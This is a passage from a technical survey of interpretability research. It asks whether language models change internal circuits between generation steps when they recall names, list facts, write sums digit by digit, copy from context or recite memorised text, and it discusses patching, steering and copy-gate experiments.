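
We would expect the second outcome if recall is a single process that has become easier. The first outcome would be half of a double dissociation, provided that the subject matters at the first step. The researcher could check this using a text with a different first token, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. The other half would concern the components that complete "York".

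The third outcome would also suggest a change of circuit, because some components would have fetched the location at the first step and others would read out the result at the second. "York" would still depend on the statue, however. If both patches have a moderate effect, the model relies on both sources, and comparing effect sizes across several tokens of one answer would show whether the balance between them changes.

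The third outcome has a precedent in copying. Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), is about to appear for the second time. They transferred the output of a single attention head, at the position just before the word, into a prompt without the earlier occurrence, and measured the probability of the word's second token one step later. Some heads raised it, so these heads had already passed on information about the rest of the word before the model reached its first token. These heads had little overlap with those that copy token by token. A recalled name might work the same way, but the words in this experiment were in the prompt and did not have to come from the weights.

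The results will probably depend on the name. Several city names start with "New", so the model needs information about the subject to choose between them. By contrast, Sok and colleagues say that "Leon" leads to "ardo" almost regardless of the question. The researcher should therefore analyse the two kinds of name separately.

### Causal studies that come close

Literature searches have found no study that patches the subject's representation separately for the first and second tokens of one answer, although the necessary methods exist. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) added noise to the subject of a factual statement and restored one internal state at a time. On average over 1,000 statements, restoring the state at the subject's last token had a decisive effect. In some cases an earlier part of the subject mattered more, or no part stood out, so a patch at the last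 token alone could miss the subject's contribution.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) patches in the state from another subject at either the subject position or the final token. In the early and middle layers, patching at the subject transferred the other subject's identity in 90 to 100% of cases, while patching at the final token did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, patching at the subject succeeded in 2 to 4% of cases and patching at the final token in 88 to 97%. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but it is between positions at different depths of a single prediction. Running the same comparison with the first answer token already in the context would come close to the Superdome experiment.

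Two other studies do compare successive steps, but each step is a separate answer that requires a new fact, whereas "New" and "York" belong to the same fact. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) asks models for several answers to one question and adds noise to either the subject or the previous answers. At the second answer, restoring clean activations after either kind of noise changed the probability of the answer by about 0.55 at the peak, so both the subject and the previous answers mattered. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, found that a patch at the comma after the first answer had the intended effect on the next answer in 78.4% of cases, compared with 14.8% for a patch at the word in the question that names a shape.

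Experiments that edit facts in a model's weights give more direct evidence about the tokens within one answer. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method for undoing such edits. It also reports a test in which edited models had to start their answers with the token that the unedited model would have chosen. Without this constraint, the edited and unedited models seldom chose the same first token, but with it, their continuations agreed much more often. The select-then-complete account predicts this, since the edit disturbed the start of the answer more than the rest. But if an edit can be undone, the original fact may still be in the weights, and the first token could have led the model to recall it again.

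*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in LLaDA, which generates text by filling in blanks over several steps. The researchers took edits that made the model predict every token of a new answer correctly while all of them were blank. After they revealed the first token, the model got at least one of the others wrong in 33.1 to 53.4% of cases. The method had optimised the edits only for the fully blank state, so they did not reliably work once part of the answer was visible. In both kinds of model, the edits had less effect on the rest of an answer once its first token was visible. Neither experiment identifies which components, if any, took over.

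## Lists of facts and multi-digit sums

When a model lists three French cities, its second answer has to differ from its first. When it writes a sum one digit at a time, each digit depends mainly on a different column. Both tasks change a little from one step to the next, so a change of mechanism would be less surprising than in the middle of a name.

### How a model avoids repeating an answer

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia found evidence that a model listing cities raises the scores of all the cities at every step and then lowers those it has already named. The alternative was that its attention heads promote a different city each time, so that only the next answer gets a high score. Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, using three wordings of each question.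 They studied only lists with three correct answers, which for Llama left an average of 122 of the 168 countries but only 1,235 of the 8,790 actors.

All their measurements come from the last token before an answer begins, so they concern how the model selects the answer's first token, not how it completes the answer. The answers they compare are also several generation steps apart, because the model generates the rest of a name and the next list number in between.

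Multiplying the outputs of a layer's attention heads and MLP neurons by the model's output matrix shows which words the layer promotes. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the subject's own name, such as "France". The MLP layers raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given, much more strongly than attention did. From layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers, and the MLP layers' scores for them fell too.

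These outputs mix information from the whole prefix. To separate the sources, Yan and Jia developed *Token Lens*, which keeps only what attention collects from a chosen set of tokens T. For one layer, that part is

Σ_h W_O,h Σ_{j∈T} p_hj v_hj

where p_hj is the weight that head h gives to token j, v_hj is that token's value vector and W_O,h is the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream. They converted the result into word scores as before. For the MLP layers, which can't read other positions, they used a *knockout*. They set all attention from the last token to the chosen tokens to zero and measured how the MLP layers' word scores changed.

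When the subject was knocked out, the MLP layers promoted the answers less. This supports the view that attention brings "France" to the last position, where the MLP layers use it to promote French cities. Attention to an earlier answer, such as "Paris", lowered that answer's score, and the MLP layers strengthened the effect. Earlier answers also made the MLP layers promote the cities still to come, though less than the subject did. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may be reusing computation from the earlier answer.

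The noising experiments described earlier fit this account. The peak effects were about 0.55 at the second answer and similar at the third, and the subject's peak effect was also similar at the first. These numbers alone can't show what the earlier answers contribute, because noise in "Paris" could make "Lyon" less likely either by ending the suppression of "Paris" or by removing a cue for French cities. The knockouts suggest that both happen, but they measure what the MLP layers write, not whether the model then repeats "Paris". Information about "Paris" could also still reach the last token through the positions in between.

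### Three cities, one at a time

Suppose the prompt is "List three cities from France:" and the model answers "1. Paris 2. Lyon 3. Marseille". The scores below are invented, with the same promotion each time and 6 points subtracted for suppression.

| Text so far ends in | Paris | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1." | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| "2." | 9 − 6 = 3 | 8 | 7 |
| "3." | 9 − 6 = 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 7 |

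After "1.", attention brings in the subject, the MLP layers promote all three cities, and "Paris" wins. Nothing is suppressed because there are no earlier answers. After "2.", the model promotes "Paris" again, but it also attends to the "Paris" already in the text and lowers its score, so "Lyon" wins. After "3.", it suppresses both "Paris" and "Lyon". In the real models, however, the MLP layers' scores for the answers grew from one answer to the next.

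At the first answer, attention in the late layers already lowers the score of "France", which is in the text but would be a wrong answer. If the same heads suppress "France" after "1." and "Paris" after "2.", the mechanism stays the same throughout and only its input changes. The published results are totals for whole layers, so they don't show whether the same heads do both.

Yan and Jia tested whether some heads promote and others suppress. They counted a head as promoting if its score for the subject or any of the three answers was more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if any of those scores was more than one standard deviation below it. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress. Yan and Jia conclude that recall and suppression may not be independent, but their measure is not specific to repetition. The correlation also appeared at the first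 answer, when there was nothing to repeat, and a head with large outputs of any kind would cross both thresholds more often.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies how the smaller Pythia models learn to handle a repeated name. When Pythia 160M performs worst on this task during training, one head gives the repeated name under 1% of its attention at the last token and barely affects the name's score. As the model recovers, the head attends to the name far more and starts to lower its score strongly. A head like this could be present throughout a list but have no earlier item to suppress when the model generates the first one.

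Producing a list therefore looks like a change of balance. No known component is needed for the first answer but not the second, and the subject mattered about equally for all three answers. After the first answer, earlier answers also affect the output, both by suppressing their own repetition and by promoting new answers. The step from the first answer to the second is a borderline case, like the second "Shakespeare" in the Hamlet example. The step from the second to the third may only be a change of input. In lists of five films, the same pattern continued at the fourth and fifth answers.

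Yan and Jia measured the layers' word scores and the effect of the subject at all three answers, and the effect of earlier answers at the second and third. The claim that a separate suppression circuit becomes necessary at the second answer is an inference. A researcher could test it by disabling the heads that suppress "Paris" after "2." to see whether the model repeats itself, then disabling the same heads after "1." for comparison. Even a clear result would show only half of a double dissociation if every answer depends on recall.

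### Three digits in one token

The number of steps a model takes to write the answer to a sum depends on its tokenizer. Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits, so it writes the answer to 347 + 231 as the single token "578", while Gemma 2 writes "5", "7" and "8" in three successive steps.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked in both kinds of model for groups of MLP neurons that each serve one digit position. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, none of which involved a carry. For each neuron and each column they computed a *Fisher score*,

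F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

where c is a pair of digits in that column, such as 7 and 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. The number of problems with this pair is n_c, the neuron's activation on them has mean μ_c and variance σ_c², and μ is its mean over all problems. A neuron with a high score for the units column responds to the units digits and varies little with the rest of the problem. The neurons above a threshold form the circuit for that column.

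In Llama 3 8B, the circuits for addition took up about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers. At thresholds of 0.7 or higher, fewer than 2% of neurons belonged to more than one circuit. The best thresholds for the units and tens circuits were lower (0.6 and 0.5), so those two circuits probably overlap more.

To test what the circuits do, Baeumel and colleagues replaced one circuit's activations at the last token of a problem with those from a second problem. If the first problem's result is 578 and the second's is 773, replacing the units circuit's activations should give 573. For addition, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the probability of the expected mixed result and, in brackets, the share of problems in which it became the model's answer.

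| Model | Units circuit | Tens circuit | Hundreds circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31 (51%) | 23 (33%) | 46 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 (24%) | 18 (15%) | 30 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 (44%) | 43 (54%) | 37 (51.5%) |

In every case, the expected mixture of the two results gained more than any other mixture, which is good evidence that the groups affect different digits. But the separation is far from clean. When the researchers replaced the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 points, the expected answer gained 31, and answers that took both the tens and the units from the other problem gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that were not mixtures of the two results. These figures also come from the best of seven thresholds for each circuit, and some other results were much weaker. In subtraction, the tens circuit of Llama 3 70B produced the expected answer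 in only 7.5% of problems.

Carries seem to depend on something other than the units circuit. In one test, the first problem was 347 + 231 = 578 and the second was 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry. Replacing the first problem's units circuit with the second's raised the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, much more than that of 582, which has both.

In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, the three circuits therefore work in parallel within a single generation step, so the idea of a switch between steps doesn't apply.

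### Sums written digit by digit

A model that generates each digit as a separate token could use each digit's circuit in turn. Baeumel and colleagues tested one such model, Gemma 2 9B, but only at the first digit of the answer. The hundreds circuit contained 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons in a layer and continued to the last layer. The tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank, and there was no units circuit. Replacing the hundreds circuit's activations with those from another problem raised the probability of that problem's hundreds digit by roughly 90 percentage points. They call this result "somewhat trivial" because the intervention changed most of the neurons.

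The Fisher score labels a neuron by the digits it responds to at one particular step, so a neuron that helps to add whichever column is next would count as part of the hundreds circuit at the first step and part of the tens circuit at the second. The scores therefore don't establish that the tens circuit takes over at the second step and a units circuit appears at the third. If the tens circuit were as large as the hundreds circuit, the two would have to share at least 40% of the neurons in a layer, since each would contain at least 70%.

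Two earlier models that generate numbers one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, also seem to compute the last digit later. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each digit from the model's internal vector at the last token. While the two models were predicting the hundreds digit, the probes identified that digit accurately and the tens digit less accurately. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, which has to produce the whole number at once, the probes could identify all three digits.

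The errors of the single-digit models are consistent with this. These models tended to get the first digit wrong when the middle digits added up to 9, as in 147 + 255, where the carry into the hundreds depends on the units digits. They appear to use the next column when computing a digit, but not the one after it. However, the probes covered only the last position, so they would miss a units digit that the model computed while processing the question and stored at an earlier position. None covered the steps that produce the second and third digits.

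In small models trained only on arithmetic, researchers can compare steps directly. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head reads the current column for the basic sum. Another reads the next column to the right for a carry or a sum of 9, and the third reads one column further right for a carry. At the next step, all three heads move one column to the right.

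They also disabled all the heads one step at a time. Disabling them at the step that writes the second digit produced 97 answers in which only that digit was wrong, while the next most common error pattern occurred seven times. Each of the other steps likewise affected mainly one digit. The model thus does most of the computation for a digit at a single step, but it uses the same three heads each time. The steps therefore differ in their input, although the first two and last two digits also use slightly different versions of the procedure.

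A circuit diagram could make the same behaviour look like a change of circuit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) analyses 46 models, most with two or three layers, and maps each circuit as a set of *nodes*. In a five-digit addition model, keeping 48 of the 152 nodes preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping 48 random nodes preserved none. A node is a head or an MLP layer at one token position, so a head that works on two successive digits counts as two nodes, and the list of nodes changes at every step even if the components stay the same.

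Their models also differ in whether each answer step does its own computation. Quirke and Barez's one-layer model used nothing it had computed before the equals sign. In the later models, the answer steps used carries that came from computations at the digits of the question. Redundancy also makes individual heads hard to test, as it did with the two copying routes in Llama-2-7B. In a model that both adds and subtracts, a group of heads delivered the borrow in subtraction. Replacing the whole group's output always changed the answer digit, but replacing any single head's output had almost no effect.

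Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large language models add in the same way, so a change of circuit remains possible in Gemma or Mistral. To test this, a researcher could give Gemma 2 9B the correct first digit, compute the Fisher scores again at the second step, and identify the neurons found only in the first step's hundreds circuit and those found only in the second step's tens circuit. Replacing each group at both steps would test for a double dissociation. If most neurons belong to both circuits, and replacing them changes the hundreds digit at one step and the tens digit at the next, the model is applying the same components to a new column.

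## Recalling from memory and copying from the text

Once a model has recalled a name, the name is part of the prefix, so the model could copy it at the next mention instead of recalling it again. Research on the choice between recall and copying began with prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, creating a conflict at a single answer token. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, traced such conflicts about capital cities to specific attention heads. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed similar conflicts through two models by reading out predictions at intermediate layers and editing attention patterns. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, point out that this work mostly used one-word answers. With such answers, recall and copying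 compete within one forward pass, and the model has no later step at which to switch between them.

### Steering a model between its sources

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, made models change their source by adding a vector to their internal state. They started from 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of relation, such as the continent a place is on, and had a language model write two short contexts for each. Both contexts contain the same wrong answer. Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, for example. The relevant context places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. The steering vector for layer ℓ and location k is the difference between the average internal states in the two conditions:

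v(ℓ,k) = μ_irrelevant(ℓ,k) − μ_relevant(ℓ,k)

The location k can be the subject, the wrong answer in the context, or the last token of the prompt. Farahani and colleagues steer a model by adding α·v to the residual stream at the tokens of that location. A positive α should push the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying.

They tested the vectors on two sets of questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions, keeping only questions that a model could answer both from memory and from a context. To move a model from copying to recall, they gave it a context that asserted a wrong answer and counted how often the steered model gave the right one. To move it from recall to copying, they gave it a context that mentioned the wrong answer without connecting it to the question, and counted how often the steered model gave that answer. For the results in the table, they put the question before the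 context and steered at the tokens of the wrong answer. The table shows the best result over all layers, and includes both figures where the paper gives two for the same result.

| Model | Questions | Copying to recall (α = 30) | Recall to copying (α = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | PopQA | 66% | 34% |
| Gemma2-2B | EntityQuestions | 42% or 53% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | PopQA | 73% or 74% | 46% or 54% |
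| T5Gemma-2B | EntityQuestions | 74% | 39% |
| OLMo-2 1B | PopQA | 25% | 15% |
| OLMo-2 1B | EntityQuestions | 36% | 17% |

Steering towards recall worked best in early layers, such as layer 6 of Gemma2-2B, where the right answer almost never appeared without steering. Steering towards copying worked best later, at layer 12 of the same model.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall because it required a weaker intervention, although every success rate in the table is higher for recall. An α of −3 was enough to induce copying at all three locations, and it hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall took an α of 30, caused sharp spikes in perplexity (a sign of disfluent text) and worked only at the wrong answer. The tenfold difference in α may partly reflect a difference in the lengths of the two vectors, which come from different layers. The success rates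 are also hard to compare, because a model that copies an unrelated word isn't answering the question. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have made copying easier to induce.

In Gemma2-2B, steering at the wrong answer reduced attention to that answer in later layers and increased attention to the subject of the question. The memorised answer then became more likely than the copied one. The MLP layers also contributed slightly more to the memorised answer, but this effect was statistically weak.

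These experiments show that researchers can induce a switch, but not that models switch on their own between generation steps. Farahani and colleagues changed the prompt's representations before the answer began. They also scored the answer as a whole, so a reply that started with the copied name and ended with the recalled one would count as a failure for a switch in either direction.

Steering at the last token of the prompt weakened copying but did not bring back the memorised answer, and Farahani and colleagues take this to mean that the model had already accepted the context. If so, part of the choice between recalling and copying is stored at earlier positions, where attention heads can read it at every step of the answer. Steering only after the first answer token would show whether the choice can still change at that point.

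Detecting whether a model switches between recalling and copying without any steering would require a measurement at every step. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between the context and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that can be adjusted to control which one the model uses. Recording a model's position along this direction at each token of a long answer would be a reasonable first way to look for unprompted switches. Patching could then test any that appear.

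### In-context heads and parametric heads

Steering changes a model's behaviour without identifying the components that copy or recall. Kahardipraja and colleagues sorted the attention heads of three models into two groups using a method called AttnLRP, which passes the score of an answer backwards through the network and gives each component a share. In the *open-book* condition, the prompt included a passage with a false answer, and they analysed the heads' contributions to that answer. In the *closed-book* condition there was no passage, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly from memory. The score for head h is

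D_h = E_open[R_h(false answer)] − E_closed[R_h(true answer)]

where R_h is the sum of the head's positive contributions over all token positions and E is the average over questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are the *parametric heads*. Each group makes up about 10 to 15% of a model's heads.

The researchers then disabled each group and measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the replies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling 20 heads lowered this score by 14 to 64%, depending on the group, the dataset and the type of passage, and disabling 100 lowered it by 44 to 69%. Disabling random heads made little difference. The sorting also held on a second dataset that the researchers had not used for it. Disabling in-context heads did clear damage when the model had a passage to read, while disabling parametric heads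 did the most damage when it had none. Disabling 20 in-context heads did about as much harm as disabling 100 heads chosen only because they attend most to the answer.

The pattern resembles the double dissociation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in small transformers, and it has the same limitation, because it comes from comparing two kinds of prompt. The contributions are summed over token positions and averaged over questions, so they can't show whether a model switches heads during an answer.

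Subtracting one condition from the other also makes the two processes look more separate than they may be. Suppose one head contributes 5.0 to copied answers and 4.9 to recalled ones, while another contributes 0.6 and 0.1. The first scores 0.1 and the second 0.5, so the second ranks higher as an in-context head even though it contributes much less to copying. A head that matters greatly for both would appear in neither list. Counting only positive contributions also leaves out how a head suppresses the competing answer.

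Even so, the two lists could be used to test for a switch, because each identifies a set of components with a known effect. A researcher could take a text that mentions a recalled name twice and disable each set at only one mention at a time. A model that moves from recall to copying should need the parametric heads at the first mention and the in-context heads at the second. The researcher would first have to narrow down the in-context group, since Kahardipraja and colleagues found that some of its heads process the instructions in a prompt while others retrieve text from it. Disabling the heads that process instructions could also prevent the first mention, for reasons unrelated to copying.

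### Copying by token and copying by meaning

A model can also change how it copies. Feucht and colleagues found two copying routes in Llama-2-7B. One relies on *token-level* induction heads, and the other on *concept-level* induction heads, which copy whole words. Suppose a text is about to repeat "the windowpane", and the tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". At the second "the", token-level heads attend to "window", the token that comes next. Concept-level heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

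When Feucht and colleagues disabled the concept-level heads, the model became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms. Another experiment supports the idea that these heads carry meaning rather than spelling. The researchers took the heads' outputs from a prompt asking for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child" and inserted them into a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of a different Japanese word. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

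Disabling 32 token-level heads turned verbatim copying into paraphrase. The prompt gave Llama-2-7B the same sentence twice to encourage copying. The intact model repeated it exactly. With the heads disabled, it moved phrases around, left one out and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension, a more compact equivalent. The evidence is example outputs rather than a count, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because disabling that many produced the effect without stopping copying altogether. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects were less clear.

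The content of the paraphrase still comes from the prompt, so the model has not returned to recalling a fact from its parameters. Without the token-level heads, it can reproduce the meaning, but its general knowledge of language influences the wording more. An early difference, such as "on" instead of "to", may also cause later ones by changing the prefix.

This switch was also induced, and it was permanent because the heads stayed disabled at every position. In the intact model, both kinds of head are active at the same step, as in the "windowpane" example, but the balance between them could change within a word. At "the", a concept-level head might help choose the whole word, while token-level heads might matter more for spelling it out. To test this, a researcher could disable each kind only at the first token of each word, then only at the remaining tokens.

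### Changing the first mention of a name

A simpler test, which needs no access to a model's components, is to replace a name the model has recalled in its answer and check which name it writes next. In the earlier example about *Hamlet*, a researcher would change the first "Shakespeare" to "Marlowe" and cut the text off just before the second. If the model continues with "Marlowe", it must have used the earlier mention. If it continues with "Shakespeare", the name must have come from the weights, since it is no longer in the text.

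Counting the names, however, shows only which influence was stronger. The logit of "Shakespeare" minus the logit of "Marlowe" gives more detail, because this difference may have three parts. The model may prefer one name in any text because it is more common (b), it may recall the author from the title (r), and it may copy the earlier mention (c). To separate these parts, the researcher also tests the model on the same two versions of a text about *Doctor Faustus*, which Marlowe wrote. The numbers below are invented.

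| Play in the text | "Shakespeare" at the first mention | "Marlowe" at the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet* | b + r + c = 9 | b + r − c = −1 |
| *Doctor Faustus* | b − r + c = 3 | b − r − c = −7 |

The average of all four scores is b = 1. The averages for the two plays are 4 and −2, and half the difference gives r = 3. The averages for the two names are 6 and −4, so c = 5. In all four texts, the model would write whichever name came first. A researcher who only counted names would conclude that the model had stopped recalling and was now copying, even though recall still contributes 3 points. This would be a change of balance, because a change of circuit would require r to be close to zero at the second mention.

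The calculation assumes that the parts add together and that a false statement doesn't change how strongly the model recalls the author. To check this, the researcher can replace the first mention with a phrase that names nobody, such as "a famous playwright". The text about *Hamlet* should then score b + r = 4. A score of 8 would mean that the false name had weakened recall, or that the two names influence the model to different degrees.

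The test can't show whether the model copies "Marlowe" as the most recent surname or processes the sentence as a claim about who wrote *Hamlet*. The contrast that Farahani and colleagues used would help separate these possibilities. If "Marlowe" appeared in an unrelated sentence and still influenced the answer as much, a simple form of copying would be more likely. Stopping at the second mention is best, because every further copy gives the model another example to follow, and at the extreme the text turns into a loop.

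Daniels and colleagues applied the same logic when they gave their small model misleading labels. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines conflict between a model's own earlier answer and a document. Jeripity Venkata asked five large models 450 factual questions under two conditions. In one, a false statement came directly before the question. In the other, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, followed by a message that introduced the false statement as a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time in the first condition and 85.1% in the second. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.4% and 84.0%.

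A model's earlier answer therefore seems to make it less likely to accept a contradiction. The model could be recalling the answer from memory again, or it could be copying its earlier answer from the text. The wording of the second condition may also have had an effect, because it states that there is a disagreement.

In the second condition, all five models followed the false statement less often when the question was about a more popular subject. Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 84.6% of cases for the least popular third of the questions and 53.8% for the most popular third. The model's own answer was in the text either way, so copying it can't easily explain the difference. The weights probably still influenced the replies, although a false statement about a popular subject may also be less plausible. The experiment is related to the name test, but it leaves the model's answer intact and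 adds a conflicting source, whereas the name test would put a wrong answer in the model's own turn. It also measures only replies, so it can't show which components produced them.

### Models with a copying gate

Some models have separate parts for copying and for generating words, along with a number that determines how much each part counts at every step. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a well-known example, the *pointer-generator network*, to summarise news articles. The probability of the next word w is

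P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · P_copy(w)

where P_vocab covers a fixed vocabulary and P_copy covers the words of the article, each weighted by the attention it receives. The network computes the gate p_gen anew at every step from its current state, the word it has just produced and what it is attending to in the article. At a value of 1 it only generates, and at 0 it only copies.

How to interpret the gate's values depends on how it was trained. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a similar switch with labels that required copying for names and words outside the vocabulary, so its values partly reflect a rule that the researchers chose. The pointer-generator network had no such labels and learned from the summaries alone when to copy.

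In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) recorded the gate of a pointer-generator network for every word of its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The gate ranges from 0 (copy) to 1 (generate), and it averaged 0.204, so the network mostly copied. At the end of sentences the average was 0.915, and end-of-sentence punctuation made up 92.1% of tokens with a gate above 0.95. The network typically copied part of a sentence from the article, then generated a full stop to cut it short. A network trained on one-sentence summaries with freer wording generated almost everything and copied mainly proper nouns and quotations.

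This switch occurs unprompted between generation steps and can happen several times in one summary. Ordinary language models may not do the same, because the designers built two routes and a gate into this network. Moving the gate from 0.2 to 0.9 is a change of balance by the definitions used so far, since both routes still contribute. Moving it to nearly 0 or 1 is close to a change of circuit, but only in the final stage, because both routes depend on the same earlier computations.

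Wilber and colleagues also overrode the gate to make the network generate more often. It then produced only simple paraphrases, and it made factual errors and invented details. Generating therefore could not replace copying at many of those steps.

Readers often can't tell from a summary which route produced a word. In 52% of cases, the full stop and the four words before it also appeared together in the article, so copying could have produced the same full stop. The gate doesn't directly measure how much each route contributed to a particular word either. Suppose it gives copying a weight of 0.8 and generation 0.2, and the chosen word has a probability of 0.05 under copying and 0.5 under generation. Copying then contributes 0.04 to the word's probability and generation contributes 0.10, which is 71% of the total, even though the gate gives copying more weight.

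### Copy-Paste Language Models

Copying gates went out of fashion when transformers arrived, since attention can already retrieve earlier tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, reintroduced them in transformers with up to 1.7 billion parameters. A new output component, the *copy-paste head*, assigns an attention weight to each earlier position and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. This gives a second set of next-token probabilities, p_CP, alongside the usual p_LM. The model combines them as

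p(w) = (1 − λ) · p_LM(w) + λ · p_CP(w), with λ = c · (1 − s)

Here c is the probability of an extra vocabulary entry that stands for copying, and s is the weight the copy-paste head gives to a *sink*, an option it can use when no earlier token is suitable. The effective gate λ is therefore high only if the model both starts to copy and finds something to copy. Training uses only ordinary next-token prediction and doesn't label any token as a copy.

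This design lets software literally change the circuit between steps by running a component at some and skipping it at others, unlike in an ordinary transformer. Because c is known before the copy-paste head runs, the software can first draw from the vocabulary, including the extra entry, and run the head only if that entry comes up. The probabilities of the final tokens are exactly the same as with the formula above. The choice is partly random, so the software may run the head on one occasion and skip it on another, even with the same prefix.

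Godey and Artzi report averages of c and s over 5,000 long documents. The probability of the copying entry rises with position in the document and the probability of the sink falls, so these models copy more as the text grows. The same values are available at every token of a single text. In the Hamlet text, λ should be close to 0 at the first "Shakespeare", which the copy-paste head cannot produce. Its value at the second mention would indicate how far the model had moved towards copying. Changing the first mention to "Marlowe" would show whether λ stays high when the copied name contradicts the one stored in the weights.

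The gate could also help to check attribution methods, since the share of a token's probability that comes from the copy-paste head is known exactly:

share(w) = λ · p_CP(w) / p(w)

If λ is 0.8, p_CP gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.9 and p_LM gives it 0.1, the total is 0.74, and the copy-paste head contributes 97% of it. An attribution method should assign nearly all of this probability to that head. It should also report no change between two steps where the head's share is the same, even if the prefix has grown. Checking this would expose the normalisation artefacts described earlier. If p_LM is also 0.9, the head's share is 80%, but setting λ to zero would leave the probability at 0.9, so ablation alone would miss the head's contribution. The same model can therefore provide known cases of a component that contributes without being necessary.

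The model may still be copying when the gate is low. Godey and Artzi looked for induction heads in the rest of the network using a random sequence repeated once, 128 tokens in total. The copy-paste models had 4, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. The new component now does much of the copying, but the remaining heads can still copy a token through p_LM. Researchers can't detect such copying by checking whether a token has appeared before, since about 60% of the tokens in the training data occur earlier in their context. They can therefore use the gate to show that an attribution method misjudges the final stage, but a method that passes this check could still be wrong about copying in the layers below.

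## Memorised passages reproduced word for word

Language models can reproduce long passages of their training data exactly. Some words in these passages are neither in the prompt nor easy to guess, so the model must have stored them in its weights. Other words, such as "much" after "thank you very", are so predictable that almost any English model would write them. A model might therefore rely on its memory of the passage for some tokens and on its general knowledge of language for the rest.

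### Two models that differ by a few passages

Testing this requires knowing what the model would have written without training on the passage. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model. Both copies received the same data in the same order, except that the researchers replaced some of the data for one copy, the *treatment model*, with new passages. The other copy was the *control model*. The passages came from 100 documents published after Pythia's training data was collected, and the researchers also made versions with the tokens in random order.

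The control model correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens that the treatment model had recited. General knowledge of language is enough to predict that 25%. The share is probably higher in ordinary prose, because some of the recited passages were shuffled, which made them nearly impossible to predict.

### Patching the trigger

The *trigger* is the prompt that starts a recitation. To find out whether a later token depends on it, Huang and colleagues kept the trigger and all the tokens recited so far in the text. They then replaced the residual stream at one trigger position, in one layer, with the vector from a random text, and checked whether the model still predicted the memorised token. They repeated this for every position and layer. If p_l is the share of replacements at location l after which the model still predicts the memorised token, the *causal dependency score* for step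 t is

d_t = 1 − min_l p_l

A score of 1 means that replacing the vector in at least one location always changes the prediction, and a score of 0 means that no single replacement ever does. (The paper prints max instead of min. With max, one location without any influence would bring the score to 0, which contradicts the paper's statement that d₁ is always 1.)

The share of recited tokens that depend on the trigger starts at 100%, which the method guarantees, and falls as the recitation continues. At the first step, the model predicts from the last trigger position, so replacing that position's vector in the last layer replaces the prediction itself. From the second step on, the trigger can affect predictions only through its stored keys and values, and the last layer's output at that position no longer matters. Some of the initial drop could therefore also occur in text that is not recited.

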